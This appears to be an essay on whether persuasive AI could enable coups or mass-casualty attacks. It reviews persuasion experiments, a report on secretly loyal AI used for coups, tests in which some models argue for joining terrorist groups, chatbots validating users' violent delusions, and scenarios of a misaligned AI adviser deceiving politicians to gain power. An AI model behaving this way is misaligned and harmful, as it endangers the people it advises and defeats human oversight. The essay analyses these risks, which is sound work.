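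A better-documented case is a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of it. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna advertised on ordinary job sites, interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time staff. When one applicant asked about the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

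Luna needed little persuasive skill because the applicants wanted jobs. But they also had reasons to trust the offer that didn't depend on Luna. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. When Luna later recommended dismissing a worker after months of warnings, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. An AI agent without a company's backing would have to gain that trust some other way, perhaps by paying in advance or lying about who it was.

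### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

Luna hired people for work that software could not do, and did the rest itself. The trade publication Blooloop reports that it chose the shop's products, prices and opening hours, decisions a manager would make in another shop. With software in that role, an owner would not have to persuade a manager who objected to a plan.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to states in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing or holding a country has always required soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the administration, and enough citizens to go along. Even dictators have had to take into account that any of these groups can refuse, as KGB commanders did in Moscow in 1991. If AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers and officials as well as people can, a leader can remove this check by replacing those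 who might refuse, without changing anyone's mind.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI systems with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and use them to gather power until they could stage a coup. They conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

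Persuasion is one of several abilities that matter in the last of these routes, but the first needs very little of it once the machines are in place. Progress in AI could therefore make cooperation less scarce and persuasion less valuable. For example, a system that could persuade a colonel to join a coup might arrive at the same time as systems that make the colonel's help unnecessary.

The argument is weakest at the stage before the machines are in place, when legislators still have to fund them, generals have to accept them, and engineers have to build and test them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want these people to use their leverage while they have it. Among other things, they recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If this worked, the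 machines would sometimes refuse as well. They already do on a very small scale. Another Andon Labs agent refused when Fortune journalists asked it to buy firearms, and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel letterhead.

To stage a coup with military AI, a would-be dictator only needs legislators and generals to agree to buy it, which they may want to do anyway because other countries are buying it. Their agreement is much easier to get than a colonel's agreement to join a coup, and getting it may not require deceiving anyone.

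### Deals that benefit both sides

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect persuasion to stay valuable. He thinks most persuasion works by truthfully showing people that something is in their interest. He compares a good persuader to a market maker in finance, who buys shares from anyone who wants to sell, sells them to anyone who wants to buy, and takes a cut.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate before he became president. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, and many of them would have preferred other seats. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and arranged swaps that gave senators seats they valued more, and they owed him for it. He became very powerful although many senators disliked and distrusted him. Binder expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI system could keep track of what far more people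 want and find far more such deals.

The seat Johnson offered was an incentive, but a senator also had to believe that Johnson could deliver it, and Johnson first had to work out which swaps were possible. If all of this counts as persuasion, incentives become a form of persuasion rather than a substitute for it, and persuasion's share of any risk grows by definition. It is more informative to count as persuasion only what changes people's beliefs about an offer. Much of Johnson's advantage then comes from knowing what everyone wanted, which is closer to search.

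Binder still identifies a danger that we would miss by focusing on manipulation. Suppose an AI system offers each of 100 officials a deal worth 10 to that official, and each accepted deal gives the system power that costs every official 0.5. Accepting leaves an official 9.5 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each gains 10 and loses 50, ending up 40 worse off even though the system has told no lies. Competing AI systems might limit this by offering better terms, though Binder worries that a small advantage could compound until one system dominated.

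Such deals suit a seizure of power better than a massacre. Someone who plans to kill thousands of people has little to offer that would leave a helper better off, unless the helper shares the aim or does not know about it.

### While some of the work still needs people

Machines will not replace everyone at once. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, guesses that AI could run a vending business without people now, a retailer like Walmart in about two years, and health care in about five. He has an interest in the answer, but even his timeline includes a period in which AI does some of the work and people do the rest.

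Persuasion could matter more during that period than before it. Suppose a coup needs 20 military units to obey, and each human commander independently obeys with probability 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative, because a coup is partly a coordination game in which real officers watch one another. The plotters then replace some commanders with machines that always obey. The table compares their chance of success with and without a persuader who raises each remaining commander's probability to 0.9.

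| Human commanders left | Chance without the persuader | Chance with the persuader | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 24 |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 27 |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 17 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With 20 human commanders, the persuader makes the coup about ten times as likely to succeed, but it will still probably fail. With six, the persuader only doubles the chance of success, but this is the largest increase in percentage points. The increase shrinks as the number of human commanders falls below six, and is zero when there are none.

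Persuasion may also require the fewest resources in the meantime. Building an army of robots takes factories and years of procurement, while an AI system needs little more than a network connection to persuade people.

How much persuasion matters depends on who the attacker is. A general can give orders, and a government can hire saboteurs and accept losing most of them. A small group that needs the knowing help of one particular microbiologist has no authority over that person and probably cannot make a credible threat. If the microbiologist does not already share the group's aims and would not help for money, persuasion may be its only remaining option.

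## How far can today's AI change what people do?

Researchers have tested whether AI can change people's opinions on public policy or get them to give up small sums of money, because they cannot ethically test whether it could talk a microbiologist into helping with an attack. AI does both well once people have agreed to talk to it. Its observed effects outside experiments have been much smaller, partly because few people start such conversations.

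### How far one conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran what are probably the largest public experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, people who talked with one of the leading models moved about 9 to 12 points towards its side. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers checked again a month later and found that around 40 percent of the effect remained.

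In the same study, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion could add more. In the method that worked best, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, a second model predicted how far each would change the participant's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all the models, training of this kind increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. An attacker without access to the largest models could therefore get a capable persuader by modifying a model that runs on an ordinary computer.

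Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible, an increase of 27 percent. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only 0.4 points, but the models knew at most the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and their demographic details, far less than a close friend would know.

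A fact-check of 466,769 claims from the conversations showed that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the experiments, reports that 15 to 40 percent of a model's claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and a later correction could undo the increase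 in belief. But an attacker would not tell the model to be accurate, and the target may never hear a correction.

Chatbots shift people's views less when they already have a firm preference. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. That is a large effect for a political message, but less than half the shift on policy issues in the British experiments. Most people presumably object far more firmly to helping with a mass killing than to a rival candidate.

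### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

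| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool showed them the AI's instructions, which of their own conversations had worked, and what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers also made it take about 92 seconds over each message and write around 55 words. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with almost 300 words.

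The limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among both human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver. That helps in arguments about rent controls, where most people know few of the facts. It would less obviously help a poisoner recruit a laboratory technician, whose reasons for refusing would have little to do with missing information. It could help with deception, because an attacker posing as a safety inspector needs plausible details quickly.

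People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. By contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no difference on immigration policy between a chatbot that introduced itself as a human and one that introduced itself as an AI.

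### From opinions to actions

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people donated after talking with an AI or a canvasser. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

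The donations were real but tiny. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers overstate this result, because people may decide differently about larger sums. Giving up 21 pence of a bonus costs a person almost nothing, while someone who helps a plot could lose their freedom. The result also does not show that a system that is good at changing opinions will be good at changing behaviour. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the most information-rich conversations were less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, the researchers instead told the AI to explain what each donation would achieve.

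Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the plot. An attacker who tricks someone into revealing a password only needs to be believed for a few minutes. A recruit to a weapons programme has to stay loyal for months or years, so a persuader whose influence mostly disappears within months would have to keep renewing it.

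### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Most of these experiments measured persuasion in general. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on manipulation, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and dietary supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one option. Others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one. The model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false promises, in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half.

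Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model used such tactics and whether it changed people's minds. They counted the tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8 percent did when it wasn't. The model changed more beliefs than the cards did with or without these instructions, and the instructions made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds.

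Results on the other topics were mixed. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen beliefs people already leaned towards, but not reverse them. On supplements, more people switched sides when the model had those instructions. A test that counts manipulative tactics may therefore be a poor measure of a model's influence, and a model that seldom uses them can still be persuasive.

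The effect on behaviour was less consistent than the effect on beliefs. Each topic included two requests to act, one involving part of a small bonus. The model outperformed the cards on only two of the six requests, getting more people to sign a petition and to put bonus money into the investment plan they had chosen. It had no detectable effect on donations to a campaign group, willingness to pay for a supplement, or requests for advice from a professional.

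The effects in India also differed from the other two countries' on nearly every measure, so results from British and American volunteers may not hold elsewhere. King (2026), who announced the research in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company, which now has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, left terrorism out of these experiments.

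### Attention as a bottleneck

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than changing their minds. On this view, persuasion takes two steps, since people have to receive a message before they can accept it.

Chen and colleagues measured both how much a chatbot persuades people and how many people will talk to one. In their survey experiments, a chatbot and a campaign video each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. When they offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, or about 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages. If 5 percent of those 73 changed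 their minds, the chatbot persuaded about one in every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to about one in 1,100, while getting a tenth of viewers to talk to the original chatbot would raise it to one in 200.

Their estimate of the cost per persuaded voter comes from a simple division:

cost per persuaded voter = (cost of reaching one person) / (chance that reaching them changes their mind)

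Recruiting people through an advertisement that offered them no payment cost $3.68 per chatbot conversation. At 0.05 voters persuaded per conversation, that is $74 per voter persuaded. Recruiting through a survey company cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per voter persuaded. The estimate for an ordinary video advertisement was $100.

The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect would survive outside a survey. Forced viewing exaggerates what an advertisement does in real life, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The paper used 1 percent for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. If the video kept 14 percent, it would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent, it would cost between $340 and $530.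 The chatbots were early 2025 models or older, and newer ones are probably more persuasive. The estimates are good evidence that reaching people is a large part of the cost, but they do little to show that AI persuades voters more cheaply.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects outside studies and also found little sign of them. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign sent voters chatbot messages and reported that 1.7 percent replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, and they did worse than the polls had predicted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models, which found that none of the five it covered gained a real audience.

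The election result is weak evidence. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an AI effect of half a point would not have been visible. Most of the money also went to one-way advertisements, whereas the experiments found the largest effects in conversations. The low reply rate is more informative because it comes from the kind of exchange in which AI did well in the laboratory.

Linch reaches a similar judgement, placing current systems somewhere between the average person and the average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include deception and building relationships. This is lower than the laboratory results alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to a general impression of how little AI persuasion has achieved in the world. Linch is only moderately confident in this judgement.

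One test outside the laboratory did find a strong effect. According to Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts argue with people on Change My View, a Reddit forum. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 percent of human users did, sometimes by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. But users post their opinions there to have them challenged, so the accounts did not have to win anyone's attention.

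### Who lacks attention?

A reply rate of 1.7 percent is a serious problem for a political campaign, which needs to change many thousands of votes, but it might not be for a violent group that needs five recruits. At that rate, 100,000 messages would lead to 1,700 conversations. In the midterm campaign, 10 to 20 percent of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which would give the group 170 to 340 long conversations. However, some recipients might report the message, and few of those who replied would have the skill or access the group needed.

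A plotter who already works with the target can also get their attention easily. The plotter can use an AI system to plan what to say and then say it in person. None of the experiments described here tested this approach, and the plotter would lose much of the AI's benefit, because its speed and volume are of little use when a human has to do the talking.

The attention problem is smallest for AI systems that people already choose to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some of their conversations are about politics. An outsider cannot easily use those conversations to recruit anyone, but the company that runs the chatbot could. So could someone who secretly altered its instructions or training, or possibly the AI system itself if it had goals of its own.

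### What averages leave out

An attacker needs only a few people to do something extreme, so the average effect on everyone else is irrelevant. If willingness to help with an attack followed a bell curve, and agreeing required being at least four standard deviations above the average, about 32 people in a million would agree. An AI system that moved everyone up by 0.3 standard deviations would more than triple that number, to 108 in a million. If it moved everyone except the people close to agreeing, the average shift would be almost the same, but the number would stay at 32.

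The experiments cannot show which is closer to the truth, because a sample of 77,000 would contain only two or three people above that threshold. People who already sympathise with a violent group may be the easiest to persuade, as antisemitic broadcasts in Germany worked best where antisemitism was already common. But they may also have heard the group's arguments so often that a chatbot would have little to add.

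Short experiments also leave out relationships that last for months. An AI system could work on many targets at once, as patiently as Jia Tan did in the XZ Utils attack. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers, and the researchers caution that AI may not do better than someone the target already knows and trusts. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow attached to them.

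Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations add up. A single policy conversation left a shift of 1.9 points after several months. If ten conversations each added that much, the total would be 19 points, but if the later ones only repeated the same arguments, it might stay close to 2. A trusted companion might have a much larger effect than either total, because people take advice from friends on matters they would never discuss with a stranger.

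### Will AI models argue for terrorism?

Even a very persuasive model would be no use to a terrorist recruiter if it refused to help. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tests how often models refuse. It tells a model to persuade someone of a position and records whether the model tries. The positions range from harmless (cake is better than pie) to clearly harmful (the person should join a terrorist group).

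In the first round of tests, in August 2025, many leading models that would refuse to help a user commit a crime would try to persuade another person to commit it. Even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused on these topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost every case.

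Gemini's result depended on the set-up. Its compliance rate fell to 75 percent when the researchers dropped two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the task as research. It fell to about 25 percent when they set the model to reason for longer before answering. The other two models almost always refused at either setting, which suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour.

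The test measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds. No one had to decide whether to join anything after reading the model's arguments, and a model can write an argument for terrorism that would convince nobody. Kowal and colleagues note that researchers could not ethically test success on such topics. They infer that success is possible because AI has changed people's beliefs about vaccines, conspiracies and elections, but none of that evidence involves persuading someone to kill.

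Refusals also matter less to a determined attacker than to a casual one. Anyone can download and retrain the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive in 2025, and a group that could repeat their work could presumably also train the model not to refuse. A group without that skill would need a commercial model that complies, and at least one was available in early 2026.

### Users who turned to violence

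The best evidence about extreme acts comes from individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he planned to assassinate the queen, it called the idea wise. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years.

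The chatbot probably didn't give him the idea. Earlier in 2021 he had applied for jobs with the military and the Ministry of Defence Police, apparently to get close to the royal family, and he created the chatbot only a few weeks before the attack. The judge also found that he had become psychotic. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, and a human friend might have talked him out of the plan or called the police, but both are hard to prove.

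In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. In the preceding months, ChatGPT had repeatedly agreed with his delusion that she and others were plotting against him, and had assured him he was sane. He already had a long history of mental illness and alcohol problems. The argument that the chatbot contributed is stronger than in Chail's case, because it had months to influence Soelberg and endorsed the belief that seems to have led to the killing. Nobody can say whether he would have killed his mother without the chatbot.

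Several families have also blamed chatbots for suicides. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, which urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

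Chatbots have so many users that some tragedies would follow long conversations with them even if the conversations had no effect. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the worldwide rate of roughly six killings per 100,000 people a year, there would be almost 50,000 killings a year in a population that size. OpenAI estimated at the time that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have become dangerous anyway, and people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis.

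Unlike the experiments, the transcripts from Chail's and Soelberg's cases show a chatbot supporting a violent or delusional idea that most friends would have challenged. As far as anyone knows, nobody had set the chatbot up to do this; it agreed with what the user already believed. Agreeing with a user is different from persuading a reluctant person, and it would help an attacker mainly with people who were already close to violence. Such people rarely have access to a guarded laboratory or the patience for a long technical project. Chail and Soelberg both acted alone with simple weapons.

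## Would much more persuasive AI overcome the other obstacles?

AI already beats expert humans at persuasion by text, a result that Clark (2026) calls "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. Researchers have measured this on opinions and small donations. A far more persuasive system might also help overcome other obstacles, because people control materials, laboratories, armies and money. An actor who could win over the right people could obtain most of the other inputs a catastrophe requires.

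In the invented five-step pathway, perfect persuasion only at the step for people raised the overall chance of success from 0.0003 to 0.001. If a persuader could also win over a supplier, an expert, a possible informer and a driver, and so doubled the chance at every step, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to about 0.01. If persuasion made every step except skill certain, the overall chance would be 0.05, the same as the chance for skill.

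Money is already a general way to get other people's help, yet Aum Shinrikyo had millions and did not get a competent bacteriologist. Persuasion would add most where people control something they refuse to sell. Some people define "superpersuasion" to include bribery and blackmail, which makes it easier to argue that superpersuasion would overcome the other obstacles but hides how much persuasion itself contributes.

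### Backing a human leader

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system seeking power could pick an ambitious person and help them take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries without AI, so the system would need to be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans. A dictator can then order people to build whatever the system needs, as Stalin ordered an atomic bomb. The argument assumes that political skill explains much of these men's success, that an AI system could give that skill to someone else, and that the new leader would keep cooperating.

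The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. The friend meant that people notice new ways of gaining power and push back, whereas a computer program doesn't resist an attacker.

History gives some support to the view that persuasive skill is not enough without the right circumstances. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, when Hitler was already a practised speaker, and about 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. In January 1917 Lenin, in exile in Zurich, told an audience that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, but he was in power by November. Bonaparte was already a victorious general when he addressed the legislators during his coup of 1799, and they still shouted him down. His speech helped him less than his brother's misleading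 claim to the soldiers that deputies with daggers were terrorising the assembly, after which the soldiers cleared the hall.

The essay replies that an AI system could also keep trying through years of failure until an opportunity came, or help to cause a crisis. It could back many leaders at once and give more help to those who made progress. How well this works depends on whether the leaders fail for separate reasons. If a country has a 10 percent chance of a serious crisis in a given decade and no outsider can take power without one, backing 1,000 leaders there cannot raise the chance of success above 10 percent. Backing one leader in each of 20 such countries could raise the chance of at least one success to 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰), if crises occur independently and every backed leader whose country has a crisis succeeds. But the successful leader might govern a country with no advanced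 industry.

A leader might also sideline an AI adviser once he or she no longer needed it. The conservative politicians who arranged Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 expected to control him, but he sidelined them within months.

If one AI system were far more persuasive than anyone else, it could probably keep such a leader's trust, so the objection from disloyalty would be much weaker. The system would still have to wait for a crisis unless it could also cause one. Lenin and Hitler both took advantage of crises far beyond their power to create.

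### What obedience cannot supply

Stalin's bomb also shows the limits of cooperation. He could give orders to almost anyone in the Soviet Union, yet the first test came four years after the full-scale effort began in August 1945. The country had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. It managed this so quickly partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project and a convinced communist, had passed on details of the American design. Fuchs supplied knowledge that Stalin could not have obtained by giving orders at home, but the Soviets still had to build the plants.

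Persuasion can therefore get people to share skills they already have, but it cannot supply skills that nobody has, and it shortens the work itself only a little. Staff at the Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan took five years to master a process even though its designers were willing to teach it. Greater persuasiveness would not remove this limit, although a group that kept all its helpers loyal could wait longer. The limit matters much less if the means already exist, as with a finished weapon that an officer can fire.

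A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI system would do with power if it could persuade anyone but could not run a civilisation without people. Another reader answers that it would persuade people to speed up the deployment of robots that could replace them. This assumes that someone can build such robots, so robotics would be the binding constraint in this scenario until the robots worked.

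### Advisers who are usually right

Cody Rushing's essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes an AI adviser that people benefit from believing. Rushing thinks that people who worry about persuasion wrongly imagine a salesman with a clever pitch. In the essay's main example, a politician ignores an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician starts listening to the system. Later it claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Staff who use the same system have noticed similar signs, and reports written with its help support the claim. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the system supplies the weakest available. Many of its surprising claims have turned out to be true, and the politician has no special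 reason to doubt this one.

Rushing assumes that the AI system outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, that it is trying to deceive them, that its developers have failed to train this out of it, and that nobody has taken precautions. Even under these assumptions, Rushing concludes that the system could get most people to accept something slightly outside what they would normally believe, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

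A commenter replies that politicians already rely on biased experts who may exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived this. Rushing answers that human advisers could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that the decision-makers still judged whom to believe. The commenter accepts that people would be tempted to defer to such a capable system, but objects to calling the problem persuasion, since it depends on the system's competence. Deceiving someone who trusts you is still manipulation, even if it takes no eloquence. But the commenter is right that testing how well a model argues would not measure this danger. Jia Tan, too, won over the maintainer of XZ Utils mainly by doing good work.

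Deferring to such an adviser can be reasonable even for someone who suspects an occasional lie. Suppose a politician makes 200 decisions a year and gets 40 of them wrong without AI. With an AI system's advice, the politician gets five wrong, four because the system made honest mistakes and one because it lied. Always following the advice is better unless the lie does more harm than 36 ordinary mistakes. An adviser that lied only about the most important decision could easily do that much damage, and the politician couldn't foresee the lie from the adviser's record. In Rushing's words, the system "only needs to succeed occasionally", while people may have to be vigilant all the time. But the politician could ask independent advisers about the ten most important decisions and follow the AI system on the other 190, which would keep most of the benefit.

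People already defer to AI in small ways. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, suggests that people who treat models as assistants, colleagues or partners might come to defer to them. Checking a model's answer by questioning the same model may not help. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 consultants tried to verify answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely it defended its answers. A reader of Rushing's essay mentions a British case in which police helped to keep Israeli fans away from a football match, partly because of an earlier visit that an AI system had invented. Others found the error, and the local police chief resigned. The case shows how easily officials can rely on AI, but it is weak evidence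 of whether they would catch a deliberate lie, because nobody had designed this falsehood to survive scrutiny.

The comparison with human experts fails if one AI system is far better than every other adviser. Politicians can cope with a biased expert partly because other experts of similar ability disagree. Rival AI systems could provide the same check, but as Rushing notes, they would have to be willing and able to expose the lie. A politician who stopped using the best system would also fall behind competitors who kept using it.

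### Ideologies that last

Beth Barnes made a broader argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Many people want to pass on their ideology, and ideologies whose followers try hardest to do so tend to grow. Today, children and converts absorb beliefs imperfectly, and false beliefs have some disadvantage because reality contradicts them. Highly persuasive AI could weaken both checks. People would then have reason to shut out any AI system that might convert them or their children. Barnes thinks the extreme result could be stable authoritarian rule, or isolated groups that cannot cooperate. Either would indirectly make catastrophe more likely, because such societies would manage dangerous technology badly.

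Barnes considers three kinds of system that might have such influence. The first would get half the people who talked to it to trust it above all other sources for the next few days. The second, a companion, would over some months gain about as much influence over half its users as a charismatic, opinionated partner has. The third, an assistant, would be so reliable on everyday matters that half its users would turn to it for advice and let it filter their news. Barnes gives the first a 15 percent chance, and each of the others a 30 percent chance, of being feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but calls these numbers "very made-up". The timing matters because an AI system that could plan strategically would have many other ways to gain power.

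Barnes argues that these systems would not have to change minds permanently, as long as people kept coming back before the effect wore off. If that is right, the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after single conversations would protect people from a persuader they meet once, but not from an assistant they use every day.

One commenter on the essay thinks ideologies could gain this advantage without AI companions or assistants. In the commenter's scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, and groups with the newest tools then win populations away from groups without them.

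Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Human ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to control someone. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research on mind control, had little success. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. However, the evolutionary argument and the failure of short political messages both concern brief contact with people the target has no reason to trust, so they are weaker evidence about a companion someone has talked to every day for a year. Barnes judged the threat from persuasive AI to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes.

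### When others persuade too

If everyone had persuasive AI, would the effects cancel out? A simple model suggests that this depends on what was holding people back. Let a be the strength of the case for doing something, b the strength of a rival's case against it, and r the person's own reluctance, which comes from their values, interests and fear of punishment. Suppose the chance that the person agrees is

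a / (a + b + r)

For a voter with no preference, r is 0. For someone asked to help with a serious crime, r might be 98 when a and b are both 1. The table compares the two cases.

| | Undecided voter | Reluctant accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally persuasive | 50% | 1% |
| Both sides ten times as persuasive | 50% | 8% |
| Only the first side ten times as persuasive | 91% | 9% |

Competition between persuaders protects voters completely as long as both sides become more persuasive together, but it fails if one side gets far ahead. It hardly protects against someone being recruited as an accomplice, because a rival's arguments are not the main reason people refuse. In a real plot, the rival would not know about the conversation.

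Adaptation would work better there. If people learned to distrust approaches from strangers and their reluctance also rose tenfold, to 980, the accomplice's chance of agreeing would fall back to 1 percent even with both sides ten times as persuasive. A person can also refuse to talk, which doesn't require out-arguing anyone. But people have to notice a new danger before they can adapt to it, and they have little reason to distrust an adviser who has served them well.

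The order of events could therefore matter as much as the final balance. Barnes suggests that people who adopt truthful AI assistants before powerful persuasion arrives could use them to filter out manipulation. If powerful persuasion came first, whoever controlled it could take over the effort to build trustworthy assistants. A side that was far ahead for a year might gain offices or armies that it would keep after its rivals caught up.

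### Millions of conversations

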